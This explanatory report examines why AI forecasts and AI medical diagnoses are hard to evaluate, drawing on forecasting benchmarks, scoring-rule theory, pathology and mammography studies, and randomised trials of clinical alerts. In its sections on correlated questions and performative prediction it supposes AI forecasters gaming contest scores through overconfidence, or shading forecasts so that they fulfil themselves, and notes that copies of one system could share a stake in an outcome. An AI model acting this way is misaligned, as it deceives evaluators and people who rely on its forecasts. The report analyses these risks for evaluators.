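Contest questions have to resolve quickly. A season of the Metaculus Cup lasts about four months, and a new system gets a preliminary ranking on ForecastBench after about ten days. Tests this short can miss errors that become important over longer periods. Suppose each country in a group has a true 3% chance of a coup per quarter. One forecaster says 3% and another says 1%. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by only 0.0004 on average, and by the standard used earlier for sample sizes, it would take nearly 300 independent questions to show that her 1% is too low. If the quarterly risk stays constant, the forecasts imply that a given country has a 70% or a 33% chance of a coup within ten years.

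The advice to favour the status quo may also work well over three months but badly over ten years, when much more can change. Fields that change quickly are already hard to forecast, even over short periods. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. A good forecaster can have one such surprise, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem.

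Scores also depend on the choice of questions. In one published breakdown of ForecastBench, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts and asked about changes in the number of incidents. A system can do well on these by finding the data and calculating how often such changes happen. That skill also helps with long-range forecasts, but less so when an event has no precedent. Nobody can score a ten-year forecast from one of today's systems until late 2036.

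### Testing on past questions

Developers often avoid the wait by backtesting, as researchers do with clinical models, and try to restrict the language model to what people knew before the events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why this restriction often fails. The paper concludes that forecasting ability is appreciably harder to monitor than knowledge of the past or present, because testing it involves all the usual problems of testing AI and others specific to forecasting.

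Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher in 2025 could use the question in a backtest. But a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can deduce the answer without knowing of her death, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the researcher couldn't yet have recorded a yes. Paleka and colleagues found faults of this kind in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

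Questions written from old news reports have a related fault, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. In one such dataset, simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by exploiting patterns in the questions. Some were also too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

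Search engines can leak answers as well. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines sometimes get the date wrong. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and excluded everything after September, they still got a page that mentioned the prize. The ranking of results can also leak information, even when the pages themselves are old. A search for "Wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the covid-19 pandemic. Filters can remove pages that mention later events, but preventing later interests from affecting the ranking requires a fixed archive and a search method that wasn't trained on later data.

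A model's training data may include events later than its developer reports. OpenAI gave October 2023 as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, and the model normally answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly answered that Presidents Biden and Xi had met on November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. Testing a model only on events after its release is safer, but leaves only a short period to test it on. Recent training can also help a model even when the training data doesn't contain the answers. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, acknowledges that in its backtest, models trained closer to the test period may have searched better because they were more familiar with the news.

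Developers who train models to forecast encounter the same leaks. A model trained on a question about who won an election may then easily "predict" who won the primary. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on questions made from news and filtering out later information.

A model can also match human forecasters by copying them. A model that finds a prediction market's current probability and repeats it will be about as accurate as the market, even if it has no forecasting skill of its own. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving every model the market's forecast and measuring how much each model improves on it.

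### Correlated questions

Correlated questions can mislead evaluators in live contests as well as backtests. Suppose a contest has 20 questions about policies, all of which will take effect if one candidate wins an election and none of which will if she loses. Her chance of winning is 50%. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler answers 100% each time and scores either 0 or 1. His expected score of 0.5 is twice as bad, but he has an even chance of beating every honest competitor. If another gambler bets the opposite way, one of the two will come first.

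Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They don't know whether language models do the same, but when developers compare many models and keep the one with the best score, they may select an overconfident model that was lucky. Testing over several separate periods reduces this risk, because such a model is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

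Correlation between results also makes a contest's margin of error too small if the calculation treats them as independent. In Metaculus's spring comparison, the 95% interval for the bots' average score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, assuming the 99 results were independent. If every pair of results had a correlation of only 0.05, the 99 questions would measure the average score no more precisely than about 17 independent ones, and the interval would be more than twice as wide.

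Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any of these faults inflated a published result. They also note that ForecastBench has fewer obvious leaks than other benchmarks. It asks about events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't leak, though a model can still look up the market's forecast.

### Consistency checks

Some errors are visible before any outcome is known. If a model gives a 60% chance that a country will hold an election by 2040 and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one of the numbers must be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), an earlier paper by Paleka and a partly different team, turns such rules of probability into tests. They include:

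- **Negation.** The probabilities of A and not A must sum to 1.
- **Paraphrase.** Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.
- **Consequence.** If A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B. For example, an election by 2035 can't be more likely than one by 2040.
- **And/or.** The probabilities of A and B must add up to the probability that at least one happens plus the probability that both do.

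A forecaster who gives inconsistent probabilities is less accurate than she could have been, whatever happens. If she gives 60% for A and 50% for not A, her two Brier penalties add up to 0.41 if A happens and 0.61 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 55% and 45% would reduce these totals to 0.405 and 0.605.

The team compared these violations with Brier scores on resolved questions and found that more consistent models tended to forecast more accurately. The guaranteed loss in the example is only 0.005 over two questions, too small to explain much of the difference in accuracy between models. More capable models probably make fewer logical errors and also have more knowledge of the world. If so, the checks will become less informative about accuracy once developers correct the errors directly. For example, a program could change every 60% and 50% pair of forecasts for an event and its negation to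 55% and 45%, which would pass the negation test without using any new information about the event.

A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. One who gives A a 90% chance and not A a 10% chance passes the negation test whether or not A happens. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes all four tests above, although she scores no better than chance on ForecastBench. Consistency checks can reveal faults in forecasts about 2040, but passing them is only weak evidence that the forecasts are right.

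### When the forecaster can influence events

The scoring rules in these contests assume that forecasters can't affect the outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that the computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption is reasonable for one bot among hundreds in a contest, but it would be less reasonable for a system that governments and investors consulted before acting.

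Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once she has announced it. They also give bounds on the difference. For the Brier score, the difference is easy to calculate. As before, R(p) is the probability that results from announcing p, and each point added to the forecast raises it by s points. Unless the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

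p − R(p) = s(p − 0.5)

For the lender described earlier, s was 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast for the riskier group was 83.3%, so the exaggeration was 0.2 × 0.333, or almost seven percentage points.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a different scoring rule can almost remove this incentive for yes-or-no events, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. One family of such rules gives a score of e^(Kp) × [1 + K(1 − p)] if the event happens and e^(Kp) × (1 − Kp) if it doesn't. The best-scoring forecast is then within s/K of the truth. With K = 20, a forecaster with the lender's influence would exaggerate by no more than one percentage point.

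This rule has serious drawbacks in practice. With K = 20, a small error near 100% lowers the forecaster's score almost 500 million times as much as an equally small error near 0%. The rule also gives a higher score to a high forecast that comes true than to a low one that does. In the earlier example of the weak bank, an analyst scored on her forecast of failure therefore does best by announcing that the bank will fail. She would do best by announcing survival under a mirror-image rule, so whoever chooses the rule also decides whether the bank survives. For events with more than two possible outcomes, such as a race between three candidates, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecasts arbitrarily close to the truth in this way.

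*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a similar model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in that setting.

Conditional forecasts are another proposed remedy. Instead of giving a single probability of a traffic jam, the forecaster gives one for each number of drivers who might take the road. Her announcement may change how many drivers come, but not the chance of a jam for a given number. She can still gain by influencing which of her forecasts gets tested. Suppose a patient will certainly die without an operation and has a 50% chance of survival with it. A forecaster who falsely says that the operation never works may persuade the surgeon not to operate. If she does, the patient dies, the forecast of death without the operation gets a perfect Brier score, and the false forecast about the operation is never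 tested.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that the language models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing models on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

Competition between forecasters could remove the reward for making events more predictable. Suppose two forecasters with the same information announce p₁ and p₂, people respond to the average a, and each forecaster's score is her rival's Brier penalty minus her own. The first forecaster's expected score is

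(p₂ − R(a))² − (p₁ − R(a))² = 2(p₂ − p₁)(a − R(a))

The uncertainty of the event affects both penalties equally, so it cancels out when the two forecasters are compared. If both exaggerate, their average forecast a is above the resulting probability R(a), and whoever gives a slightly lower forecast scores better. They keep undercutting each other until the average forecast matches the resulting probability. But competition doesn't help choose between several forecasts that would come true, and when an event exactly follows the announcement, both forecasters always score zero. The argument also fails if the forecasters have other reasons to want a particular outcome, as two copies of the same AI system might.

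These results are mathematical, apart from some numerical simulations by Chan. They describe a forecaster who knows how people will react and tries to maximise her expected score. They provide no evidence that any deployed language model distorts its forecasts to influence events. Training on past questions can't reward such influence, because the outcomes were already fixed when the model made its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that forecasters who likewise treat the outcome probabilities as fixed when they optimise have an incentive to make forecasts that come true. The risk of distortion would be greater if developers trained a system on live questions, or chose between systems by their live scores, after people had begun to act on the forecasts.

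## Where diagnoses are as hard to check as forecasts

Many diagnoses are not easier to check than forecasts, although the argument for giving forecasts more scrutiny assumes they are. If a doctor forecasts that a patient will die before July, anyone can check in July. If a pathologist reports that a biopsy shows atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, a second pathologist may look at the same slide and disagree, and there may be no better test to settle it. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test.

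### Imperfect reference standards

When 115 American pathologists each examined 60 breast biopsies, their diagnoses matched those of a panel of three experts 75% of the time. The match was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia. The three experts agreed unanimously on just three-quarters of the slides before discussing them. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* notes that the test may exaggerate the error rate because the slides were relatively difficult. A biopsy is therefore a good check on a report of invasive cancer but a much weaker one on a report of atypia.

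Even a small error rate in the reference standard can make a good test look bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a program flags all 50 and no one else. If the reference standard is wrong about one person in ten, it misses 5 of the 50 and counts 95 of the 950 healthy people as ill. According to the reference standard, 140 people have the disease, and the program flagged only 45 of them. An evaluator would conclude that the program's sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) is 32%, when it is actually 100%.

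*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021) explains that an imperfect reference can also make a program look more accurate than it is. A program trained on pathologists' opinions may copy their mistakes, and evaluators who use the same pathologists as the reference will count those mistakes as correct. If evaluators know how often the reference standard is wrong, they can correct the accuracy figures with simple algebra, but the usual formulas require the program's errors to be independent of the reference's.

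*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019) advises against another remedy, running a third test only on the patients about whom the program and the reference disagree, because it gives biased results. Nobody retests the patients about whom both were wrong, so the third test can only improve the program's score.

The result may also depend on which experts serve as the reference. *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy* (Shamshoian et al., 2026) compared five experts' scores with those of a program that scores breast tumours for HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target. The program's measured accuracy depended heavily on who was on the panel. The lowest levels of HER2 have no universally accepted reference standard, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models*.

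Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, show how such disagreement affects a comparison between doctors and AI. They took 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, treated the majority's answer as correct, and compared it with the answers of three other radiologists. The three matched the majority 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two.

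Elangovan and colleagues explain this by comparing an expert's answer to the toss of a biased coin. If 60% of experts choose the majority's answer, another expert with the same training will also choose it about 60% of the time. However good she is, her chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 such cases right is about one in 60,000, while someone who guesses at random will get about 50. Large differences in skill can therefore fail to show up in scores on contested cases. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices visible on the X-rays, the radiologists had an F1 score (a measure lowered by both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98 where the panel was unanimous, more than 0.22 above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Where the panel had split, the radiologists fell to 0.72, and the four AI models tested scored slightly higher, at about 0.76.

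Experts can also change their answers after seeing a program's suggestions. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, studied five pathologists who labelled 1,144 cell nuclei in breast tissue, first unaided and later with suggestions from an algorithm. Olayinka then compared their labels with the decisions of a second program. Overall agreement was almost the same in both rounds, at 55%. But of 5,188 pairs of unaided and aided labels, 515 agreed with the second program only in the aided round and 503 only in the unaided round. Practice may explain some of these changes, because the unaided round always came first. Evaluators who want an independent check still need labels from people who have not seen any program's output, just as they need definitions of sepsis that don't depend on a doctor's response to an alert.

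### Verification bias

A radiologist who reports breast cancer usually learns from a biopsy within weeks whether she was right. She usually gets no such check when she reports no cancer, because doctors rarely biopsy a breast that looks healthy. If evaluators count only the patients who had a biopsy, they leave out most of the missed cancers, an error called verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers illustrate verification bias with an imaginary screening programme for 500 people (*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, 2008).

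| | Cancer on biopsy | No cancer on biopsy | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal in 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. If doctors had biopsied only people with abnormal scans, the sensitivity would have appeared to be 100%, because nobody would have found the other five cancers.

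To correct the figures, evaluators assume that cancer is as common in people who weren't biopsied as in biopsied people with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One-eighth of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
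|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 50 | 350 | 400 |

After correction, the scan's sensitivity is 57% (67/117) and its specificity is 91% (350/383). The scan was poor at finding cancer and good at ruling it out, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures had suggested.

This correction depends on very few people. If 2 rather than 5 of the 40 biopsied people with normal scans had had cancer, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With 1 it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening 5,000 people with a test whose true AUC was 0.75 and doing biopsies on about a tenth of them. In five repetitions, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. They calculate that such a study is about as precise as one that screens 100 people and checks all of them.

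The correction also fails if doctors choose whom to biopsy for reasons that the analysis leaves out. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses a British study in which 403 men had three screening tests for prostate cancer. All three tests were negative in 221 men, and only one of them had a biopsy. He had it because a computer program had detected a lesion on his scan. Under the standard correction, his result stands in for the missing results of the other 220. Day and colleagues repeat earlier advice to biopsy a random sample of people with negative tests.

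Researchers in the American Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial followed 18,882 men for seven years and then recommended a biopsy to every man not yet diagnosed with prostate cancer, according to *Beyond PSA* (2025). The biopsies found cancer in 17% of the men whose level of PSA, the protein measured in the usual blood test, was below 3. They probably missed cancer in some of the others. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which a 12-sample biopsy found only 36% to 53% of prostate cancers, though it found at least 80% of those large or aggressive enough to matter.

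Most evaluators can't recommend biopsies to thousands of healthy people, so they wait to see who falls ill. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a woman counted as free of cancer only if she had two years of normal follow-up. A finding of cancer can take weeks to check, but a finding of no cancer takes two years, longer than most forecasts in a Metaculus contest take to resolve. Symptom checkers, programs that advise people whether to see a doctor, have the same problem. *Symptom checkers* (2026) surveyed earlier evaluations and found none that had investigated everyone the programs rated low priority, or even a random sample of them. It recommends following users for a set period and then asking a panel of clinicians what had been wrong with them.

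Waiting also causes a problem, because treatment can change what the panel sees. If a program flags a likely bacterial infection and a doctor prescribes antibiotics, the patient may recover because the drug worked or because she had a virus that would have cleared up anyway. The diagnosis was right or wrong when it was made, but the later evidence about it depends on how people responded to it, as it does with a forecast.

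### Overdiagnosis

A pathologist can be right that a woman has breast cancer even if finding it did her no good. *Modelling the overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography screening* (Gunsoy, Garcia-Closas and Moss, 2012) defines overdiagnosis as the detection by screening of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. The tumour might never have progressed, or she might have died of something else first. If doctors remove it and she stays well, nobody can tell whether the operation saved her life or was unnecessary.

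Researchers can estimate how often this happens only by comparing groups. Suppose doctors find 40 cancers among 1,000 women who are screened for ten years and 30 among 1,000 similar women who aren't. If screening just found the ten extra cancers early, the unscreened women should catch up after screening stops, as their own cancers begin to cause symptoms. If they never catch up, some of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, though nobody can say which of the 40 women had them. The ten extra cancers can be reported as 25% of the cancers in the screened group or as a 33% increase over the unscreened group.

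*Breast cancer incidence and overdiagnosis in Catalonia (Spain)* (2010) lists published estimates of overdiagnosis from negligible to more than 50%. In *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark*, Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche (2009) compared parts of the country with and without a screening programme and found 35% overdiagnosis among women aged 50 to 69 before adjustment. Ciatto (2009), in *The overdiagnosis nightmare*, replied that such comparisons might need to allow for cancers found early, and put the usual estimate at 5% to 10%. The Catalonia paper also describes a review of eight randomised trials. Where the comparison group was never offered screening, the extra cancers in the screened group persisted for many years, which is a sign of overdiagnosis. This sign was absent where the comparison group was also offered screening, but screening both groups could have caused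 overdiagnosis in both and hidden the difference.

Strictly speaking, overdiagnosis is a forecasting error. The pathologist correctly says that cancer is present, and the mistake is assuming that it would have caused harm. But patients have scans to avoid that harm, so an evaluator who checks only whether the tumour was there has not checked what patients care about.

### Should medicine be organised around prognosis?

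*The science of clinical practice* (Croft, Altman and colleagues, 2015) argues that prognosis should replace diagnosis as the framework for medical decisions, and that a diagnosis is useful only if it leads to better outcomes. Doctors want to know whether a feverish child has bacterial meningitis because a child who has it may die without antibiotics. They want to identify mild infections so that other children can avoid unnecessary drugs and tests.

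Croft and colleagues add that many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. Blood sugar and blood pressure vary gradually across the population, as does the risk they bring, but a diagnosis divides people into those who have diabetes or hypertension and those who don't. In one trial, researchers invited people at risk of diabetes for screening, and doctors treated those diagnosed to prevent heart disease. Ten years later, mortality was similar whether or not people had been invited. Croft and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that people just below the cut-off did not get the same systematic care. In back pain, by contrast, doctors first rule out rare emergencies, such as a tumour pressing on the spinal cord, and then choose treatment according to each patient's risk of lasting disability. A randomised trial found this approach effective.

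Diagnoses also change outcomes, and not only by leading to treatment. A label can give patients an explanation for their symptoms and access to support and benefits, which is why Croft and colleagues accept that some patients will prefer it to a statement of risk. A label can also cause needless anxiety, for example when a spinal scan shows harmless irregularities in the discs. A patient who hears that her spine is damaged might stop exercising and develop worse pain, which would seem to confirm the diagnosis. Croft and colleagues don't measure how often labels have such effects.

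They also acknowledge that prognosis could cause similar problems. Healthy people may spend years anxiously monitoring their risk scores, and doctors may turn a continuous risk back into categories such as "high" and "low". In acute illness, doctors would still base most decisions on diagnosis. Evidence about long-term outcomes is also hard to collect, which limits how far doctors can follow the proposal.

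If Croft and colleagues are right, a diagnosis deserves as much scrutiny as a forecast, largely because it contains a forecast. On their argument, an evaluator has to consider questions about the future even when a program's output describes the present. This weakens the thesis that forecasts need more scrutiny than diagnoses, but it doesn't imply that forecasts are easy to check.

### The MASAI trial

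The first randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening, MASAI, shows how much work those questions can take to answer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The program assigned each woman's images to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains. ICT&amp;Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results showed 29% more cancers detected in the AI group and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

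Biopsies could confirm that the extra cancers were real, but not that finding them was useful. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. If AI finds dangerous cancers that radiologists would have missed, there should be fewer interval cancers.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results.

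| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. They did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported the 12% reduction as a finding. By the sample-size standard used earlier, confirming a difference this small would take nearly 600,000 women in each group.

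The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but it doesn't rule out overdiagnosis. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it would still have been 78% if AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers. The remaining extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after more than two years, or never. However, Gommers and colleagues report fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 compared with 89), which suggests that some of the early detection was useful.

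The first women joined in April 2021 and the results appeared in January 2026. Testing a tool that detects cancers that are already present thus required random assignment, two years of follow-up and more than 100,000 participants, and the trial still did not show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

### Hurricane forecasts

Researchers can test a hurricane forecast much faster, by comparing the predicted position with the storm's actual position five days later. Evacuation decisions can't have changed the storm's path. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center, with errors up to 30% smaller five days ahead. Its forecasts of wind strength were about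 as good as the center's, and a method that combines and corrects several models did better than both.

In early October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). By 16 October, a weather company had compared the AI models' forecasts of the storm, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

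Fast checks also expose faults quickly. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' paths well, but it predicted their strength less accurately than historical averages would have. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error in strength to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms.

Hurricane forecasts can be hard to evaluate. A season has few storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to be right or wrong together, so a model can have a good year by luck. This was DeepMind's second good year in a row, however. Besides accuracy, stability matters to people who must decide whether to evacuate. Lowry explains that the hurricane center gives up some accuracy to avoid forecasts that swing back and forth every six hours. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell had the smallest errors, but at first they changed far more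 from one to the next than the center's did.

### Comparing claims by how they can be checked

The table compares several claims by how long each takes to check, whether people's response to the claim can change the result, and who or what can provide independent evidence.

| Claim | Type | Wait | Can acting on it change what the check finds? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hurricane will be at this place in five days | Forecast | Five days | No | The storm's observed position |
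| This woman has a 4% risk of breast cancer within five years | Forecast | Five years | Yes, through preventive drugs or extra scans | Later scans and biopsies in a large group |
| This patient will not recover after her cardiac arrest | Forecast | Months | Yes, completely if doctors withdraw life support | Similar patients whose treatment continues |
| This tissue is invasive cancer | Diagnosis | Days | No | Other pathologists, who nearly always agree |
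| This tissue shows atypia | Diagnosis | Days | Only if the pathologists who check it have seen the first opinion | Other pathologists, who often disagree |
| This scan shows no cancer | Diagnosis | Often two years | Sometimes, if it affects who has further tests | Follow-up, or biopsies in a random sample |
| Finding this cancer helped the patient | Forecast implied by a diagnosis | Many years | Yes, because treatment removes the evidence | A similar group without screening |

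How hard a claim is to check depends more on these properties than on whether it is a forecast. The first and third claims are both forecasts, but evaluators can score one within a week, while the other can destroy the evidence against it. A hurricane forecast is also easier to check than a report of atypia or a clear mammogram. Giving every forecast more scrutiny than every diagnosis would therefore put too much effort into checking storm forecasts and too little into looking for missed cancers.

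The label still carries some information, because people can't alter a fact about the past. A laboratory can keep a disputed slide until a better test exists, and a clinic can biopsy a random sample of people with normal scans. Cost, risk and the need for consent limit such checks, but the answer exists. No test, however, can show how a particular patient would have fared if doctors had not withdrawn her life support.

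## Ways to test a forecast that influences its outcome

Evaluators can test a forecast by comparing two groups of patients who differ only in whether their doctors saw it. They need two groups because nobody can observe the same patient under two decisions. Random assignment is the most reliable way to form these groups. If fewer patients die when doctors see the forecast, it is helping, even if its AUC falls. Without random assignment, evaluators have to make assumptions about why doctors treated some patients differently from others, which are often impossible to check.

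### Randomising access to the forecast

Researchers often randomise whole wards instead of individual patients, because a doctor who sees scores for half of her patients may change how she treats the rest. Such a cluster-randomised trial is less precise than one that randomises the same number of patients individually, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so their outcomes are correlated.

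Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested a program that forecasts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. The program relies on nurses' record-keeping, because nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take more measurements and write more notes than the rules require, often before the patient's vital signs change. At four hospitals in the north-eastern United States, 37 wards and intensive care units displayed the forecast as a green, yellow or red icon, and 37 did not. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, or about 823 per unit. If outcomes within a unit had a correlation of only 0.01, those stays would provide about as much information as 6,600 independent ones.

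| | Forecast displayed | Not displayed | Adjusted difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 36% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher |

The death rate was 0.55% with the display and 0.95% without it. NEJM Journal Watch puts this at one death prevented for every 250 patients. The rise in transfers suggests that the display might have worked by getting patients into intensive care sooner.

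However, the table counts a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so the 181 deaths exclude any patient who moved to intensive care because of the display and died there. At the other group's rates, the display group would have had 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 58 more transfers than expected at those rates. Even if those 58 patients had all died, the group's total would have been 239 deaths, well below 314.

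Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any of the events in the table, and the effect of this choice is harder to assess. If the display led doctors to discuss such orders earlier, the exclusion would have removed more dying patients from the display group than from the other group.

Forecasts can change the care that patients receive. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* describes a trial with 20,506 cancer patients in which doctors received forecasts of death together with prompts to talk to patients about their priorities. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group of doctors starts without the forecasts and switches to them at a randomly chosen time. Among visits by high-risk patients, the share that included such a conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The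 use of drugs such as chemotherapy near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%.

That reduction in end-of-life treatment spares patients side effects if the forecasts were right. But the figure covers only people who died, so it can't show whether anyone gave up a drug that would have prolonged their life. When a forecast might fulfil itself, a trial has to compare survival among everyone in each group.

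Not every trial has found a benefit. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested displays of patients' changing risk, based on continuous monitoring of the heart and breathing. Patients did no better in beds with the display than in beds without it. But doctors moved 11% of patients into or out of the display beds, which removed those patients from the analysis, and sicker patients tended to move to beds with the display. The trial shows how easily staff can undo random assignment when they believe one group has better equipment, so its result doesn't show that the forecasts were useless.

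Without a comparison group, even a large improvement is hard to interpret. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced an early warning system. Staffing, treatments or the mix of patients may have changed over the same period.

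The main drawback of a trial is how long it takes. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a stepped-wedge trial that recruited patients at four South Korean hospitals from April 2025 to March 2026. Its first results are due to be submitted in 2027. Rossetti and colleagues built their model on records from 2015 to 2019, and the final version of their paper appeared in April 2025. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials but consider them impractical for models that developers keep changing, because a model may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

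### Hidden scores and held-out groups

Running a model silently, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model, is cheaper but can't show what happens once doctors see the forecasts.

Hidden scores are more useful when they are hidden at random. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two Swedish ambulance centres. When several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free, the dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients. The computer calculated a risk score for each patient and then, at random, either marked the one at highest risk or kept the scores hidden.

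Ambulance crews measured each patient's vital signs on arrival without knowing whether the dispatcher had seen the scores. The researchers expected some dispatchers to press the button again in the hope of seeing the scores, so they programmed the computer to give the same patients the same assignment each time. Across 1,245 comparisons, the first ambulance went to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with the scores and 62.5% without them. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers stopped short of their target of 1,500 comparisons because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis.

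Hidden alerts also show which patients in the comparison group would have triggered one. Researchers can then compare only the patients who triggered alerts, so the result isn't diluted by thousands whom the forecast would never have affected. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* describes an older trial of this kind with 571 patients, in which alerts either went to a rapid response team or stayed hidden. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. If the two groups were about the same size, the data are compatible with a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

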